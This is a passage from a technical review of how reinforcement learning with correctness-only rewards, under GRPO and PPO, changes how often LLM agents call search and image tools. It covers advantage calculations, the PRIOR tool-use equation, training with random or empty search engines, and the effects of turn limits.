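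The model may not have needed to call tools as often as its starting rate of 0.63 suggests. Half of the imitation examples included tool calls, and the model could have copied their frequency before learning when the calls helped. Some of the later fall could then be the model unlearning that habit.

There is also reason to expect training to affect the use of image tools differently from the use of search. The information needed to answer a chart question is usually in the image the model already has, and a model that reads images better can extract it without drawing a line or zooming in. A search engine can supply a fact that is in neither the question nor the model's memory, such as a stranger's birthplace, which more careful reasoning won't reliably recover.

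### Efficiency or too little exploration

Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* that a model can also stop using a tool because it hasn't learned to use it well. Their agents had image zoom, a Python interpreter and web search. One model first imitated worked examples, then trained with GRPO on correct answers alone. At the first training step, about 27% of its rollouts included a tool call, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% throughout training. This was low but didn't fall, and it was close to the roughly 25% of imitation examples that contained a call.

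Kang and colleagues blame the way GRPO handles early failures. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question. Two use a tool and fail, while four of the six without a tool succeed. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each attempt with a tool gets an advantage of −1 and each successful attempt gets +1. Training then shifts the model away from the tool, even if a better call would have worked. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

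In their training run, all the attempts with tools failed on about 40% of the questions where the model tried any. All the attempts without tools failed on about 25% of the questions where it tried any of those. Part of this gap could come from group size, because a small group of attempts is more likely to fail completely than a large one. With a 60% chance of success per attempt, two independent attempts both fail 16% of the time, but six all fail only 0.4% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't prove that using tools was less reliable. Whatever the reason, when all the attempts with tools fail, GRPO has no successful example of tool use to reinforce.

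Their remedy gives stronger support to the argument. When all the attempts with a tool fail, their method keeps the reasoning that led up to a call and generates new versions of the call and everything after it. This raised an 8B model's average score across nine tests by 1.8 points over ordinary GRPO, with most of the improvement on tests that rely heavily on tools. Adding 25% more rollouts this way also scored 1.1 points higher than adding 100% more rollouts generated from scratch. These results suggest that ordinary GRPO had left some useful tool calls unlearned.

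Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar view with zooming, rotating and drawing tools. They report that training on answer accuracy from the start makes models prefer reasoning in text, and that agents from earlier work typically call a tool less than once per question. Their own models often reverted to reasoning in text alone, even when rewarded for accurate tool use and correct answers at the same time.

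They therefore split the training in two. In the first stage, the model earns rewards for using tools accurately, for example by zooming in on the right part of an image or turning a rotated page upright. In the second, the reward depends only on the answer and its format, and tools are optional. Having already learned to operate the tools, the model typically called them more often as this stage went on, whereas much the same kind of reward came with a steep fall in tool calls in *OPENTHINKIMG*.

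The tasks differed, so the first stage may not explain the whole contrast. Dong and colleagues rotated and flipped some of their documents, which makes a rotation tool more useful than it would be on an ordinary chart. But their result makes it harder to treat falling tool use as proof that the remaining calls are the right ones. The Llama model in *R1-Searcher* also fits the first-stage explanation, since it never searched unless an earlier stage had taught it to.

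Other work on image tools partly supports Su and colleagues. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes many open agents as overusing tools whenever they are available, even when direct reasoning is enough. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four families of tasks and found little evidence that tools consistently let them solve more problems. The agents often called tools on problems they could already solve without them. If the calls that disappeared in *OPENTHINKIMG* were similarly unnecessary, dropping them was sensible.

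*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a position between the two. It warns that rewards tied to tool calls can cause too many calls or too few, and proposes training on questions where the tool's output affects the answer. It also cites an audit that found that reinforcement learning improved tool use mostly by reducing the harm tools caused, and less by fixing problems the model couldn't solve alone. Accuracy could therefore rise while calls fell, as in *OPENTHINKIMG*, without the agent becoming much better at recognising when a tool would help.

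Some of the calls that Su and colleagues' agent dropped were probably copied from the imitation examples and did nothing, while others might have helped if the model had been better at making them. The size of each group is unknown, but the number of calls fell by more than 80% in a small model that had seen only 1,471 examples of tool use, which is a reason to take the exploration argument seriously.

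### Direction of change and accuracy

| System | Tool | Reward | Change in calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 7B, Jin and colleagues | text search | exact match | rose | training reward rose |
| Retrained Search-R1 agents, PPO | text search | correct answer | mostly rose towards or past the limit of three | rose, then fell in the many runs that collapsed |
| Retrained Search-R1 agents, GRPO | text search | correct answer | mostly levelled off below two | rose, then fell in the many runs that collapsed |
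| ReSearch 7B and 32B, Chen and colleagues | text search | F1 and format | rose throughout | training reward rose |
| Llama 8B without the search-reward stage, Song and colleagues | text search | F1 and format | no searches | treated as a training failure |
| OpenThinkIMG 2B, Su and colleagues | image tools | correct answer | fell from 0.63 to 0.10–0.12 per question | rose from 45.67% to 59.39% |
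| Ordinary GRPO, Kang and colleagues | image, code and web tools | correct answer | stayed at 20–35% of rollouts | 1.8 points below the resampling method at 8B |
| Second training stage, Dong and colleagues | image tools | correct answer and format | typically rose | reported as strong across visual tasks |

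## Which searches a correctness reward can remove

A reward given only for correct answers could still teach an agent to skip redundant searches under three conditions. Redundant searches must lower the chance of a correct answer, training must be able to detect that drop, and it must attribute the drop to the redundant searches rather than to the useful steps around them.

### Whether redundant searches lower accuracy

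A search is redundant if the agent would do at least as well without it. Some redundant searches are harmful, meaning the agent would be more likely to answer correctly if it skipped them, and a correctness-only reward discourages these. The rest are neutral because skipping them wouldn't change the chance of a correct answer, so the agent earns the same average reward either way.

A search is harmful if it returns a page about the wrong person and the agent relies on it. The third search in the Britney Spears rollout looks neutral.

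In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the limit on how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make, step by step from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. They didn't train the model, and a higher limit allows more searches but doesn't require them. Still, if the later searches had often been harmful, accuracy should have fallen.

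They did find harm on questions with no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but cut the rate of correctly declining to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Search-R1's reward can't discourage this kind of harm because every training question has a reference answer.

The GAIA diagnosis by Ye and colleagues also suggests that much of the waste is neutral.

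### Whether training can detect the difference

Suppose a redundant search lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. It would take about 3,300 rollouts with the search and as many without it for that gap to be twice its standard error, but a GRPO group often has only five or eight rollouts.

Even if one question barely changes the model, small updates in the same direction add up over thousands of questions. But each group of rollouts also changes the model at random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The random part shrinks only with the square root of the group size, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts per group.

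A group also needs both right and wrong answers, or every advantage is zero. If each rollout is right with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is mixed with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this to find which questions are worth training on. With eight rollouts, at least 83% of groups are mixed when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. At $p=0.9$, 57% are mixed, or 41% with five rollouts. So the agent learns little from questions it nearly always gets right, which are probably the ones where it searches most needlessly.

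Finally, the agent must sometimes skip the search. Xu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agents ended up searching exactly once on every test question. If by then they also searched once in every training rollout, there were no rollouts without a search to compare against.

### Where the blame lands

Suppose a GRPO group has five rollouts on one question. Two are right after one search each. A third is right after four searches, three of which are duplicates. The other two are wrong.

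| Rollout | Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 3 | 4, including 3 duplicates | 1 | +0.82 |
| 4 | any number | 0 | −1.22 |
| 5 | any number | 0 | −1.22 |

With only two possible rewards, these advantages depend on nothing but the number of right and wrong rollouts, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out. Each right rollout gets $\sqrt{\text{wrong}/\text{right}}$, here $\sqrt{2/3}$, and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{\text{right}/\text{wrong}}$. The wasteful success therefore has the same advantage as the two lean ones, and every token in its duplicate queries gets +0.82. (How an algorithm averages over tokens can change the weight of a long rollout.)

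If rollout 4 had also contained duplicates, they would have received −1.22. So training discourages duplicates only if they appear disproportionately in wrong rollouts. Useful searches in wrong rollouts also receive −1.22, as would the well-aimed search in the Weezer example.

PPO's second network can give different steps different advantages, but Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, show that one common setting limits this. PPO has a parameter $\lambda$ that controls how much later events count towards a step's advantage. At $\lambda=1$, with no discount, the advantage of step $k$ is

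$$A_k=R-V_k,$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V_k$ is the network's estimate, just before the step, of the chance of success. In a correct rollout $R$ is 1 and $V_k$ is at most 1, so no step can get a negative advantage, however wasteful it was. In a wrong rollout no step can get a positive one. A smaller $\lambda$ lifts the restriction.

Their own method, CARL, sets $\lambda$ to 0 and divides each rollout into segments for writing a tool call, extracting what matters from the result, and answering. The advantage of every segment before the last is the change in $V$ across it. If the estimated chance of success goes from 40% to 70% after a search, the search gets +0.30. If a misleading result lowers it from 70% to 60%, the search gets −0.10, even if the agent recovers and answers correctly.

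The reward is still exact match alone. Kumar and colleagues compared agents with 7 billion parameters on about 370 multi-hop questions that the original model had answered without tools at least once in five attempts:

| Agent | Questions on which it used a tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 87.5% | 75.1% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 82.6% | 77.2% |
| CARL | 38.6% | 87.0% |

Training the PPO agent with $\lambda=0.95$ could in principle penalise steps in correct rollouts, but the agent still searched on most of these questions. CARL searched on fewer than half of them and was more accurate.

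Better credit assignment may not explain the whole difference. CARL also replaces the raw search results with the agent's own notes, and Kumar and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. Their test for questions that don't need tools is also loose. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would pass it 83% of the time, so searching on some of these questions was reasonable.

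If a search neither helps nor hurts, an accurate estimate also gives it an advantage of zero, not a negative one. CARL probably dropped many searches because they made correct answers less likely. Its search engine matched keywords, and Kumar and colleagues traced 48% of the remaining errors in a sample of MuSiQue questions to irrelevant results.

The same point weakens Xu and colleagues' explanation that errors in the second network caused their PPO agent's extra searches on single-hop questions. If those searches were neutral, a perfect network wouldn't have penalised them either.

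### An equation for tool use

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive how fast training changes the share of rollouts that use tools. They fix one question and treat training as a process that shifts probability between possible rollouts. If $p(\tau)$ is the probability of rollout $\tau$, $R(\tau)$ is its reward (1 or 0) and $A$ is the average accuracy, then

$$\frac{dp(\tau)}{dt}=\big(R(\tau)-A\big)\,p(\tau).$$

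For example, at 60% accuracy, the probability of every correct rollout grows at a rate of 40% per unit of training time, and the probability of every wrong one shrinks at a rate of 60%.

Let $I$ be the share of rollouts that use a tool, $C$ their accuracy, and $D$ the accuracy of the rest. Adding up the changes over all tool-using rollouts gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=IC-IA=I(C-A).$$

The average accuracy is $A=IC+(1-I)D$, so $C-A=(1-I)(C-D)$ and

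$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use grows if rollouts with tools are right more often than rollouts without them, and shrinks if they are right less often. The number of calls in a rollout doesn't appear in the equation. The factor $I(1-I)$ makes the change fastest when half the rollouts use tools and slow when nearly all or nearly none do.

Here is one example of each case, starting from $I=50\%$:

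| Effect of tools | $C$ | $D$ | Initial rate of change in $I$ | Eventual $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% | 40% | +0.10 | 67% |
| Neutral | 70% | 70% | 0 | 50% |
| Harmful | 50% | 70% | −0.05 | 42% |

The last column follows from the same rule. Wrong rollouts eventually disappear and right ones keep their proportions to each other, so the final share is $IC/(IC+(1-I)D)$, using the starting values. In the harmful example, tools lower accuracy by 20 points, but the share of rollouts that use them falls only from 50% to 42%. A rollout that succeeds despite a bad tool call gets the same reward as any other correct one, so once the wrong rollouts are gone, the reward no longer reduces its share.

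In experiments with other tools, reinforcement learning has both increased tool use and reduced the harm it does. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles raised a model's average from below one tool call per rollout to about one while its accuracy improved. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied a tool that crops and enlarges images, and found that training on correct answers reduced the harm done by tool calls more reliably than it added benefits.

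### Rollouts with different search counts

The equation compares using tools with not using them, but the same rule covers rollouts with different numbers of searches. If $s_k$ is the share of rollouts with $k$ searches and $a_k$ is their accuracy, then

$$\frac{ds_k}{dt}=s_k(a_k-A).$$

Suppose a second search raises accuracy and two more add nothing:

| Searches | Share of rollouts | Accuracy | Rate of change in share |
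|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | −0.048 |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | +0.032 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | +0.016 |

Rollouts with two searches and rollouts with four are both right 80% of the time, compared with an average of 72%, so both shares grow by the same percentage. The wasteful four-search rollouts therefore remain half as common as the two-search ones, and the average search count rises from 2.0. If the two extra searches were harmful and the four-search rollouts were right only 65% of the time, their share would fall.

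This could explain why search counts rose in many text-search agents. Searching helps a lot on the standard test questions, so training favors rollouts that search enough and also reinforces the neutral searches in them.

We can also apply the rule to a single search. Among rollouts that are identical up to the point where the agent could search again, let $C$ be the accuracy of those that make the search and $D$ the accuracy of those that skip it. The derivation still holds, and $C-D$ is the comparison in the definition of redundancy. So with enough rollouts, training could remove a harmful search from the middle of a rollout without a judge to identify it, even though every token in the rollout gets the same advantage.

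However, few rollouts are identical up to their fourth search, so there is much less data for comparing rollouts at that point than at the choice of whether to search at all. Some methods create these comparisons deliberately. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) tests one of them, Tree-GRPO, which branches rollouts partway through so that several share the same opening.

### Idealisations

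Hu and colleagues assume a fixed set of possible rollouts, each with some chance of appearing from the start. They use exact averages instead of samples of five, and they let training take infinitely many tiny steps. They derive the rule from a simplified update that raises the average reward while penalising distance from the current model, and they say this update isn't an exact version of GRPO.

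The rule also treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. If tool calls hurt on most questions, the model may learn to avoid them even where they help. Tool use can then fall much further than in the harmful example above.

Training may also change how common neutral habits are. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of plain GRPO, the most common of several equally correct approaches eventually takes over. It appears in more rollouts, so it gets more updates and grows by a larger percentage than the others, whereas under Hu and colleagues' rule all the correct approaches grow by the same percentage. If 60% of an agent's correct rollouts include a pointless check, plain GRPO would eventually make the check universal. If only 40% include it, plain GRPO would eventually remove it.

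Rad and colleagues tested the effect of unreliable grading on programming problems, so this prediction about search habits is still theoretical. Dong and colleagues' work with image tools offers some indirect support. Their model learned to make three to five calls per question in its first training stage and kept doing so in the second, which did not reward tool use. A model trained for accuracy from the start stayed near one call. But some of the three to five calls were surely useful, so the result doesn't show clearly whether a neutral habit would persist.

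The equation also leaves out anything a tool contributes to learning. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model's use of image tools fell towards zero during training as its accuracy improved. But training the model without the tools from the start lowered its final accuracy, so they seem to have helped it learn before it stopped using them.

### The PRIOR experiment

Hu and colleagues tested how a model's habits at the start of training affect which habits it keeps. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, could enlarge part of an image or run Python code, but it had no search engine.

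They first trained three copies to imitate different sets of 2,000 examples. Each set had 1,500 examples that used tools and the same 500 that didn't. The tool-using examples contained one call each in the Low set, two or three in Medium, and at least four in High. They then trained all three copies the same way, with 32 GRPO updates, five rollouts per question, at most eight calls per rollout, and a reward for correct answers only.

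The results on 6,431 test questions about charts, pictures and mathematics, before and after reinforcement learning, were:

| Starting set | Accuracy | Rollouts using tools | Calls per tool-using rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.3% → 67.7% | 67.7% → 75.0% | 1.21 → 1.32 |
| Medium | 47.4% → 67.7% | 58.5% → 20.8% | 3.98 → 3.03 |
| High | 43.5% → 66.2% | 50.6% → 5.4% | 5.59 → 6.32 |

The models reached similar accuracy but used tools very differently. Hu and colleagues also tested each model without tools to see whether the tools helped. Before reinforcement learning, access to tools lowered accuracy by 14.7 points for Medium and 20.1 for High. The equation predicts that tool use will fall when tools lower accuracy this much, and both models used them far less after training.

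Before training, having tools lowered Low's accuracy by only 0.3 points, yet its tool use rose during training. Low already used tools in about two thirds of its rollouts, so training may have reinforced the more common behavior, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis. Tools may also have helped on the training questions, which differed from the test questions. The difference in accuracy with and without tools isn't the same as $C-D$, because the model chooses which questions to use them on.

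For High, training made the model use tools less often, but didn't reduce the number of calls when it did use them. Its average over all questions fell 88%, from about 2.8 calls to 0.34, which would look like a large gain in efficiency. But the 5.4% of rollouts that still used tools made slightly more calls than before. Those rollouts may have been on harder questions that needed more calls, so the increase doesn't prove that they wasted more calls.

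The pattern also wasn't universal. Calls per tool-using rollout fell for Medium. For High, they fell in the training rollouts, from about four to between 2.3 and 3.5. The experiment therefore shows that a correctness-only reward can nearly eliminate tool use without reducing the number of calls in the test rollouts that still use tools, but it doesn't show that such a reward never reduces them.

High's remaining calls don't seem to have been well chosen either. After training, it used tools on only 5.4% of questions, but having them still lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. If the calls caused all of that loss, they turned right answers into wrong ones on about half of those questions. However, some of the loss could come from the longer prompt that describes the tools.

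Hu and colleagues suspected that High's calls did badly because its examples gave little reasoning before each call, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in Low. For each of the two tools, they kept the 120 High examples with the most reasoning before calls. They added 80 of the examples without tools, trained a new copy on these 320, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. Having tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points. In a longer run of 64 updates, the new copy's tool use fell from 58% of questions to 3% by step 16, then recovered to 19%. High's tool use fell to 0.12%, and its accuracy was 3.2 points lower than the new copy's.

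High almost stopped using tools because it had learned to make poor calls, and training removed those calls without replacing them with better ones. The two copies had the same reward and the same questions, so High's drop in tool use wasn't evidence that the questions didn't need tools.

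## Training with useless or misleading search results

By the calculations above, training with a correctness-only reward should remove searches that make answers worse and leave those that make no difference. Changing what the search engine returns during training tests this directly. If every search is useless, a well-behaved agent should stop searching.

### Four search engines

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO on four search engines. Each engine returned three passages per search from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One picked passages at random. Another was BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The other two used E5, one with an approximate index that is faster but misses some good matches, and the other with the exact search from Search-R1.

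| Engine | Recall | Average exact match | Searches during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | soon stopped |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | rose gradually |
| E5, approximate | 0.261 | 0.379 | moderate |
| E5, exact | 0.304 | 0.430 | moderate |

Recall measures how well the engine finds relevant material. The scores come from testing each agent with the engine it trained on. The last column can't be more precise because Jin and colleagues show the search counts only as curves and describe the E5 agents as making "a reasonable number of calls".

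The agent trained on random passages learned to answer from memory. Its score of 0.241 is fairly close to the 0.276 that a similar model reached in the original Search-R1 experiments after training without search. A training collapse probably didn't cause its low search count, since a collapsed model would also have stopped giving usable answers.

The BM25 agent is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues think it searched more to make up for poor results, and many of those extra searches may have been necessary. But in one of the rollouts they printed, the agent clearly repeated a search. It was asked which member of the Hells Angels stabbed someone at a 1969 rock concert. Its first search identified the concert as Altamont. Its second, for the member's name, returned a passage about the Rolling Stones. It then added "individual" to the query and got the same passage at the top. It named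 Ronnie Biggs in its reasoning and Charlie Isham in its answer, and both were wrong.

The agent trained with E5 searched once, found the page about the victim and correctly answered "Alan Passaro". The agent trained on random passages placed the killing at Woodstock and answered "Manson" without searching.

BM25 had much lower recall than exact E5 on only one of the two sources of training questions. On NQ, its recall was 0.216, compared with 0.462 for exact E5. On HotpotQA, the two were almost the same, at 0.273 and 0.276. The pressure to search again may therefore have come mostly from the NQ questions, which need only one fact.

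The random engine gives the clearest result. But random passages don't help the agent and may also mislead it, so the experiment can't show which of these made the agent stop searching.

### Empty results and random results

The retraining runs from May 2026 separate useless search results from misleading ones. Some runs used a search engine that returned three random documents, and others used one that returned nothing. An empty result is just as useless as a random one, but it contains nothing that could lead the agent to a wrong answer. All the runs used Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters.

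| Engine | Model | Training questions | Algorithm | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | base, three runs | varied | varied | about 1.1, then zero within about 150 steps |
| Empty | base | NQ | PPO | rose from about 1.1 to about 3.2 |
| Empty | base | HotpotQA | PPO | stayed near 1 |
| Empty | base | HotpotQA | GRPO | stayed near 1 |
| Empty | instruct | NQ | PPO | peaked at 4.5, then zero when training collapsed |
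| Empty | instruct | NQ | GRPO | stayed near 1, then zero when training collapsed |

The agents gave up searches that lowered their accuracy but kept making searches that did not. Hu and colleagues' equation predicts this difference. No agent learned to stop querying a search engine that never returned a document. Two agents did reach zero searches, but only when their output broke down.

The equation doesn't predict the rise under PPO, though. If empty searches made no difference to accuracy, their number should have stayed roughly the same. They may have helped slightly, because Search-R1's prompt requires the model to reason again after each result, and the extra reasoning might occasionally produce a better answer. Or errors in PPO's second network may have pushed the count up by chance. These runs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the HotpotQA run shows that PPO doesn't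 always add empty searches.

It is easier to explain why the models trained with GRPO stayed near one search per question. They already searched about that often at the start, and Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that plain GRPO entrenches the most common of several equally good habits.

The choice of checkpoint can hide the growth in empty searches. The base model that reached 3.2 empty searches made only about 1.25 at its best-scoring checkpoint. A developer who kept that checkpoint would have an agent that makes fairly few empty searches, but only because the checkpoint was saved before the number built up.

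A drop to zero searches could also be a training collapse, which ended many of these runs even with a normal engine. With the random engine, learning is more likely, because all three runs dropped early, while the 3B base models usually kept searching about once with a normal engine. The 7B agent that Jin and colleagues trained on random passages also supports this explanation, since it stopped searching but still answered questions.

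### How much misleading results hurt

The explanation above assumes that random documents do more damage than no documents. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested something close to this without training the models. They gave agents HotpotQA questions and kept the prompt, the available actions and the limit of eight steps the same, changing only what came back from a search. It was either the normal result, nothing, or a paragraph from the wrong page among those supplied with the question. The scores are F1, out of 100:

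| Model | Wrong paragraphs | No results | Normal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.7 | 22.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.3 | 11.4 | 42.1 |

All three models did much worse with wrong paragraphs than with no paragraphs. The wrong paragraphs came from pages related to the question, so they were probably more misleading than random Wikipedia passages. The gap may therefore be smaller for a search engine that returns random passages. Still, one model the same size as those in the May 2026 runs dropped from 11.4 to 0.3, which makes it plausible that random documents created strong pressure to stop searching in those runs.

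The untrained models kept searching when they got bad results. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when it received wrong paragraphs, so part of its low score may come from running out of steps before it answered. Xie and colleagues similarly found that noisy retrieval makes over-searching worse in models they tested without further training. Trying again after a bad result is sensible if the next result might be better. An agent learns that the engine is never worth using only after training on many such failures.

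A real search engine is rarely wrong every time. When Zhang and colleagues made only the first result misleading and returned normal results afterwards, the 7B Qwen model scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 when it had no results. In a separate comparison, however, corrupting only the first result accounted for a large share of this model's losses, so it is uncertain how much one bad result hurts. If agents can usually recover, an occasional misleading search will lower the reward only slightly, and training will discourage such searches much less than the random-engine runs suggest.

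### Engines that fail some of the time

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* comes closer to this ordinary situation. It reports that the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks 295,331 documents needed to answer questions in three multi-hop collections. Evidence was missing for 3,321 of the paper's 9,000 training questions. The experiment compared two Qwen3-8B agents trained with GRPO, one on the original copy and the other on a copy with the missing documents added. Both were tested on the completed copy.

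An agent can still earn rewards with an incomplete search engine. The agent trained on exact match alone answered 1,697 of the 3,321 affected questions correctly at least once, including 831 that it answered correctly in every rollout. The other 866 had both right and wrong rollouts, so they affected training. Many of the right answers to these questions probably came from memory, and GRPO would have reinforced any fruitless searches that preceded them, as it can with an empty engine.

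The table shows the average number of turns in which each agent searched after training. The methods GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO give separate credit to individual steps.

| Training method | Trained on original copy | Trained on completed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 2.23 | 1.72 |
| GiGPO | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| IGPO | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| Tree-GRPO | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| Exact match only, without the affected questions | 1.72 | 2.11 |

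The first row looks like a replication of the BM25 result. The agent that trained with missing documents searched more, and it kept doing so once the documents were available. It was also less accurate, at 43.7% against 49.5%.

But the last row is evidence against this. Removing the affected questions should have made the two copies of Wikipedia almost equivalent for training, and the agents' accuracy was nearly identical (46.1% and 45.8%). Yet the agent trained on the completed copy still averaged 0.39 more searches. With different batch sizes, the exact-match agent's average also varied from 1.63 to 2.05 searches, and a Qwen2.5 agent's from 2.02 to 2.99. A difference of half a search between two single runs is therefore weak evidence. The changes in the May 2026 runs, from 1.1 to zero or to 3.2, are much larger.

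Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, made the results worse on purpose as training went on. They replaced the search engine with a language model that could write either useful or noisy documents. The chance of noisy ones at step $i$ of $m$ was

$$p_i=p_s+\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}\,(p_e-p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final chances. Halfway through training, the chance has moved only a third of the way from one to the other, so most of the decline in quality comes late. The reward was the F1 score of the answer and nothing else.

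For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the number of turns dropped sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to the model learning the correct format and eliminating unnecessary steps. This is some evidence that a correctness-only reward can remove waste from a text-search agent. However, the removed steps were probably mostly failed attempts to call the search engine. Such attempts use up turns and can leave the agent without an answer, so a correctness-only reward should discourage them.

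The later rise happened while the documents were getting noisier, so noise alone doesn't make an agent give up searching. In another comparison, about half the documents were noisy throughout training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 32.6% on seven test sets with Google as its search engine, compared with 18.5% for one trained to reason without search. An agent can apparently still learn to search when about half its results are noisy, provided the rest are useful enough.

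Two further experiments are less directly relevant to wasted searches. In *SearchGym* (2026), a 7B agent trained in a clean simulated environment made 3.71 searches on complex tasks, 37.3% fewer than an agent trained on the live web, and was more accurate. This fits the idea that reliable results lead to fewer searches, but the agents' training methods also differed. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), calls to general tools, not just search, failed at random during training. The agents coped with low failure rates but did clearly worse at 10%. This experiment tested whether agents can still learn to complete tasks, not whether they stop making useless calls.

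### What a stronger test would need

The contrast between random and empty engines is the best evidence so far that agents respond to lost reward rather than to waste itself. It comes from a few runs in a blog post, all with 3B models, and the random engine was tried only on base models. Larger models might treat an empty result differently. They also have more knowledge to use when they skip a search, which changes how much a bad result can lower their reward.

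A better experiment would train the same model with search engines that return normal, empty or random results, using both PPO and GRPO, and repeat each combination several times. It would also report accuracy alongside the search count at every training step, so that readers could see whether an agent that searched less had learned to answer from memory or had collapsed. Disabling search in some training rollouts would directly test whether empty searches affect accuracy. If rollouts with empty searches were slightly more accurate than those without search, PPO's growing search count would no longer look wasteful.

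Experiments with broken engines also test only whether an agent learns to stop searching altogether. When every search is bad, an agent can do well by never searching, so it doesn't have to learn which searches are worthwhile. A harder test would use an engine that works for only some kinds of question, for example one that returns good passages about films but random ones about sport. An agent that had learned to search selectively would keep searching on film questions and stop on sport questions. Replacing the random passages with empty results would then show whether it could learn the same distinction when useless searches did no harm.

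Finally, the researchers could repair the engine after training and count searches again. Jin and colleagues swapped engines for three of their agents, but they reported accuracy and not search counts. On Bamboogle, the agent trained with BM25 scored 0.424 when it used exact E5, the same as the agent trained with exact E5. They left the agent trained on random passages out of this comparison, so it's unknown whether an agent that has learned to avoid a bad engine would start using a good one.

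## Indirect pressures to search less

A needless search rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one if the search engine works, so a correctness-only reward does little to discourage it directly. Other parts of the training set-up can still favour shorter rollouts. Some affect every search, and others mainly affect redundant ones.

### Turn and context limits

A turn is one response from the model together with whatever its tool calls return. Training software caps the number of turns, and a rollout that reaches the cap without an answer normally scores zero. If an agent has five turns and needs one to answer, it has four left for searching. It can waste two of them without lowering its score when a question takes two searches, but when a question takes four, a single wasted search leaves it without an answer. The cap therefore discourages waste only on questions that need nearly every turn,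 and it applies to useful and redundant searches alike.

The effect of a limit depends largely on what happens when the agent reaches it. Search-R1 (Jin and colleagues) seems to let the agent answer even after its last permitted search, so the agent loses little by using every search. *SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that can search the web, open pages and run Python. It excludes rollouts that reached a limit before finishing from training, so the agents get no penalty for failing to finish.

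The clearest report of shorter rollouts under a limit comes from computer use, not search. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that look at screenshots, click and type. A program checks the final state of the computer and gives a score from 0 to 1. At the start of reinforcement learning, their smaller agent made about one tool call per turn. During training this rose to 1.4–1.9, and rollouts became 33–45% shorter at matched performance. For example, the agent learned to click File, Export and PDF in a single turn. It still used separate turns when it had to see a result before continuing, such as when an action depended on a network response.

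Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, because rollouts that finish in time earn more than those that time out. That is plausible, though only runs with different limits could test it. It also isn't clear that the agent made fewer calls in total. If rollout length means turns, as their description suggests, the agent took 55–67% as many turns but made 1.4–1.9 times as many calls in each, so the total could have fallen by as much as 23% or risen by as much as 27%.

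A search agent with a turn limit could stay within it by sending several queries at once. This works for looking up two people's birthdays, but not when the second query depends on the first result. The limit could even lead to more redundant searches, since the agent can add a query just in case without using another turn.

A tight limit can also remove searches that the agent needs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Kalyan and Andrews (2025) built 2,300 questions from Singapore court judgments and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer them. On each turn, the agent could make one call to search by keyword, search by meaning or read a section. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 85%, while its average number of turns rose from 3.7 to 6.2.

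Kalyan and Andrews then forced the trained agent to answer after a set number of turns. Its accuracy improved with each extra turn up to ten, the most they tested, while the untrained model's levelled off after six. This doesn't show that every turn was useful, because an agent stopped at turn four may have been halfway through a plan. But in a separate training run with a limit of two turns, the agent learned almost nothing. The share of its rollouts that included the correct document stayed at about 10–15%, whereas without that limit it rose from about 40% to 85%. They think too few rollouts succeeded for the agent to learn through GRPO.

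Their reward combined correctness with partial credit for finding the right document and a bonus for using fewer turns and searches. The agent took more turns despite this bonus, which suggests that many of the extra turns helped it answer correctly. But some of those turns were for reading, so the figures don't show how many searches it made.

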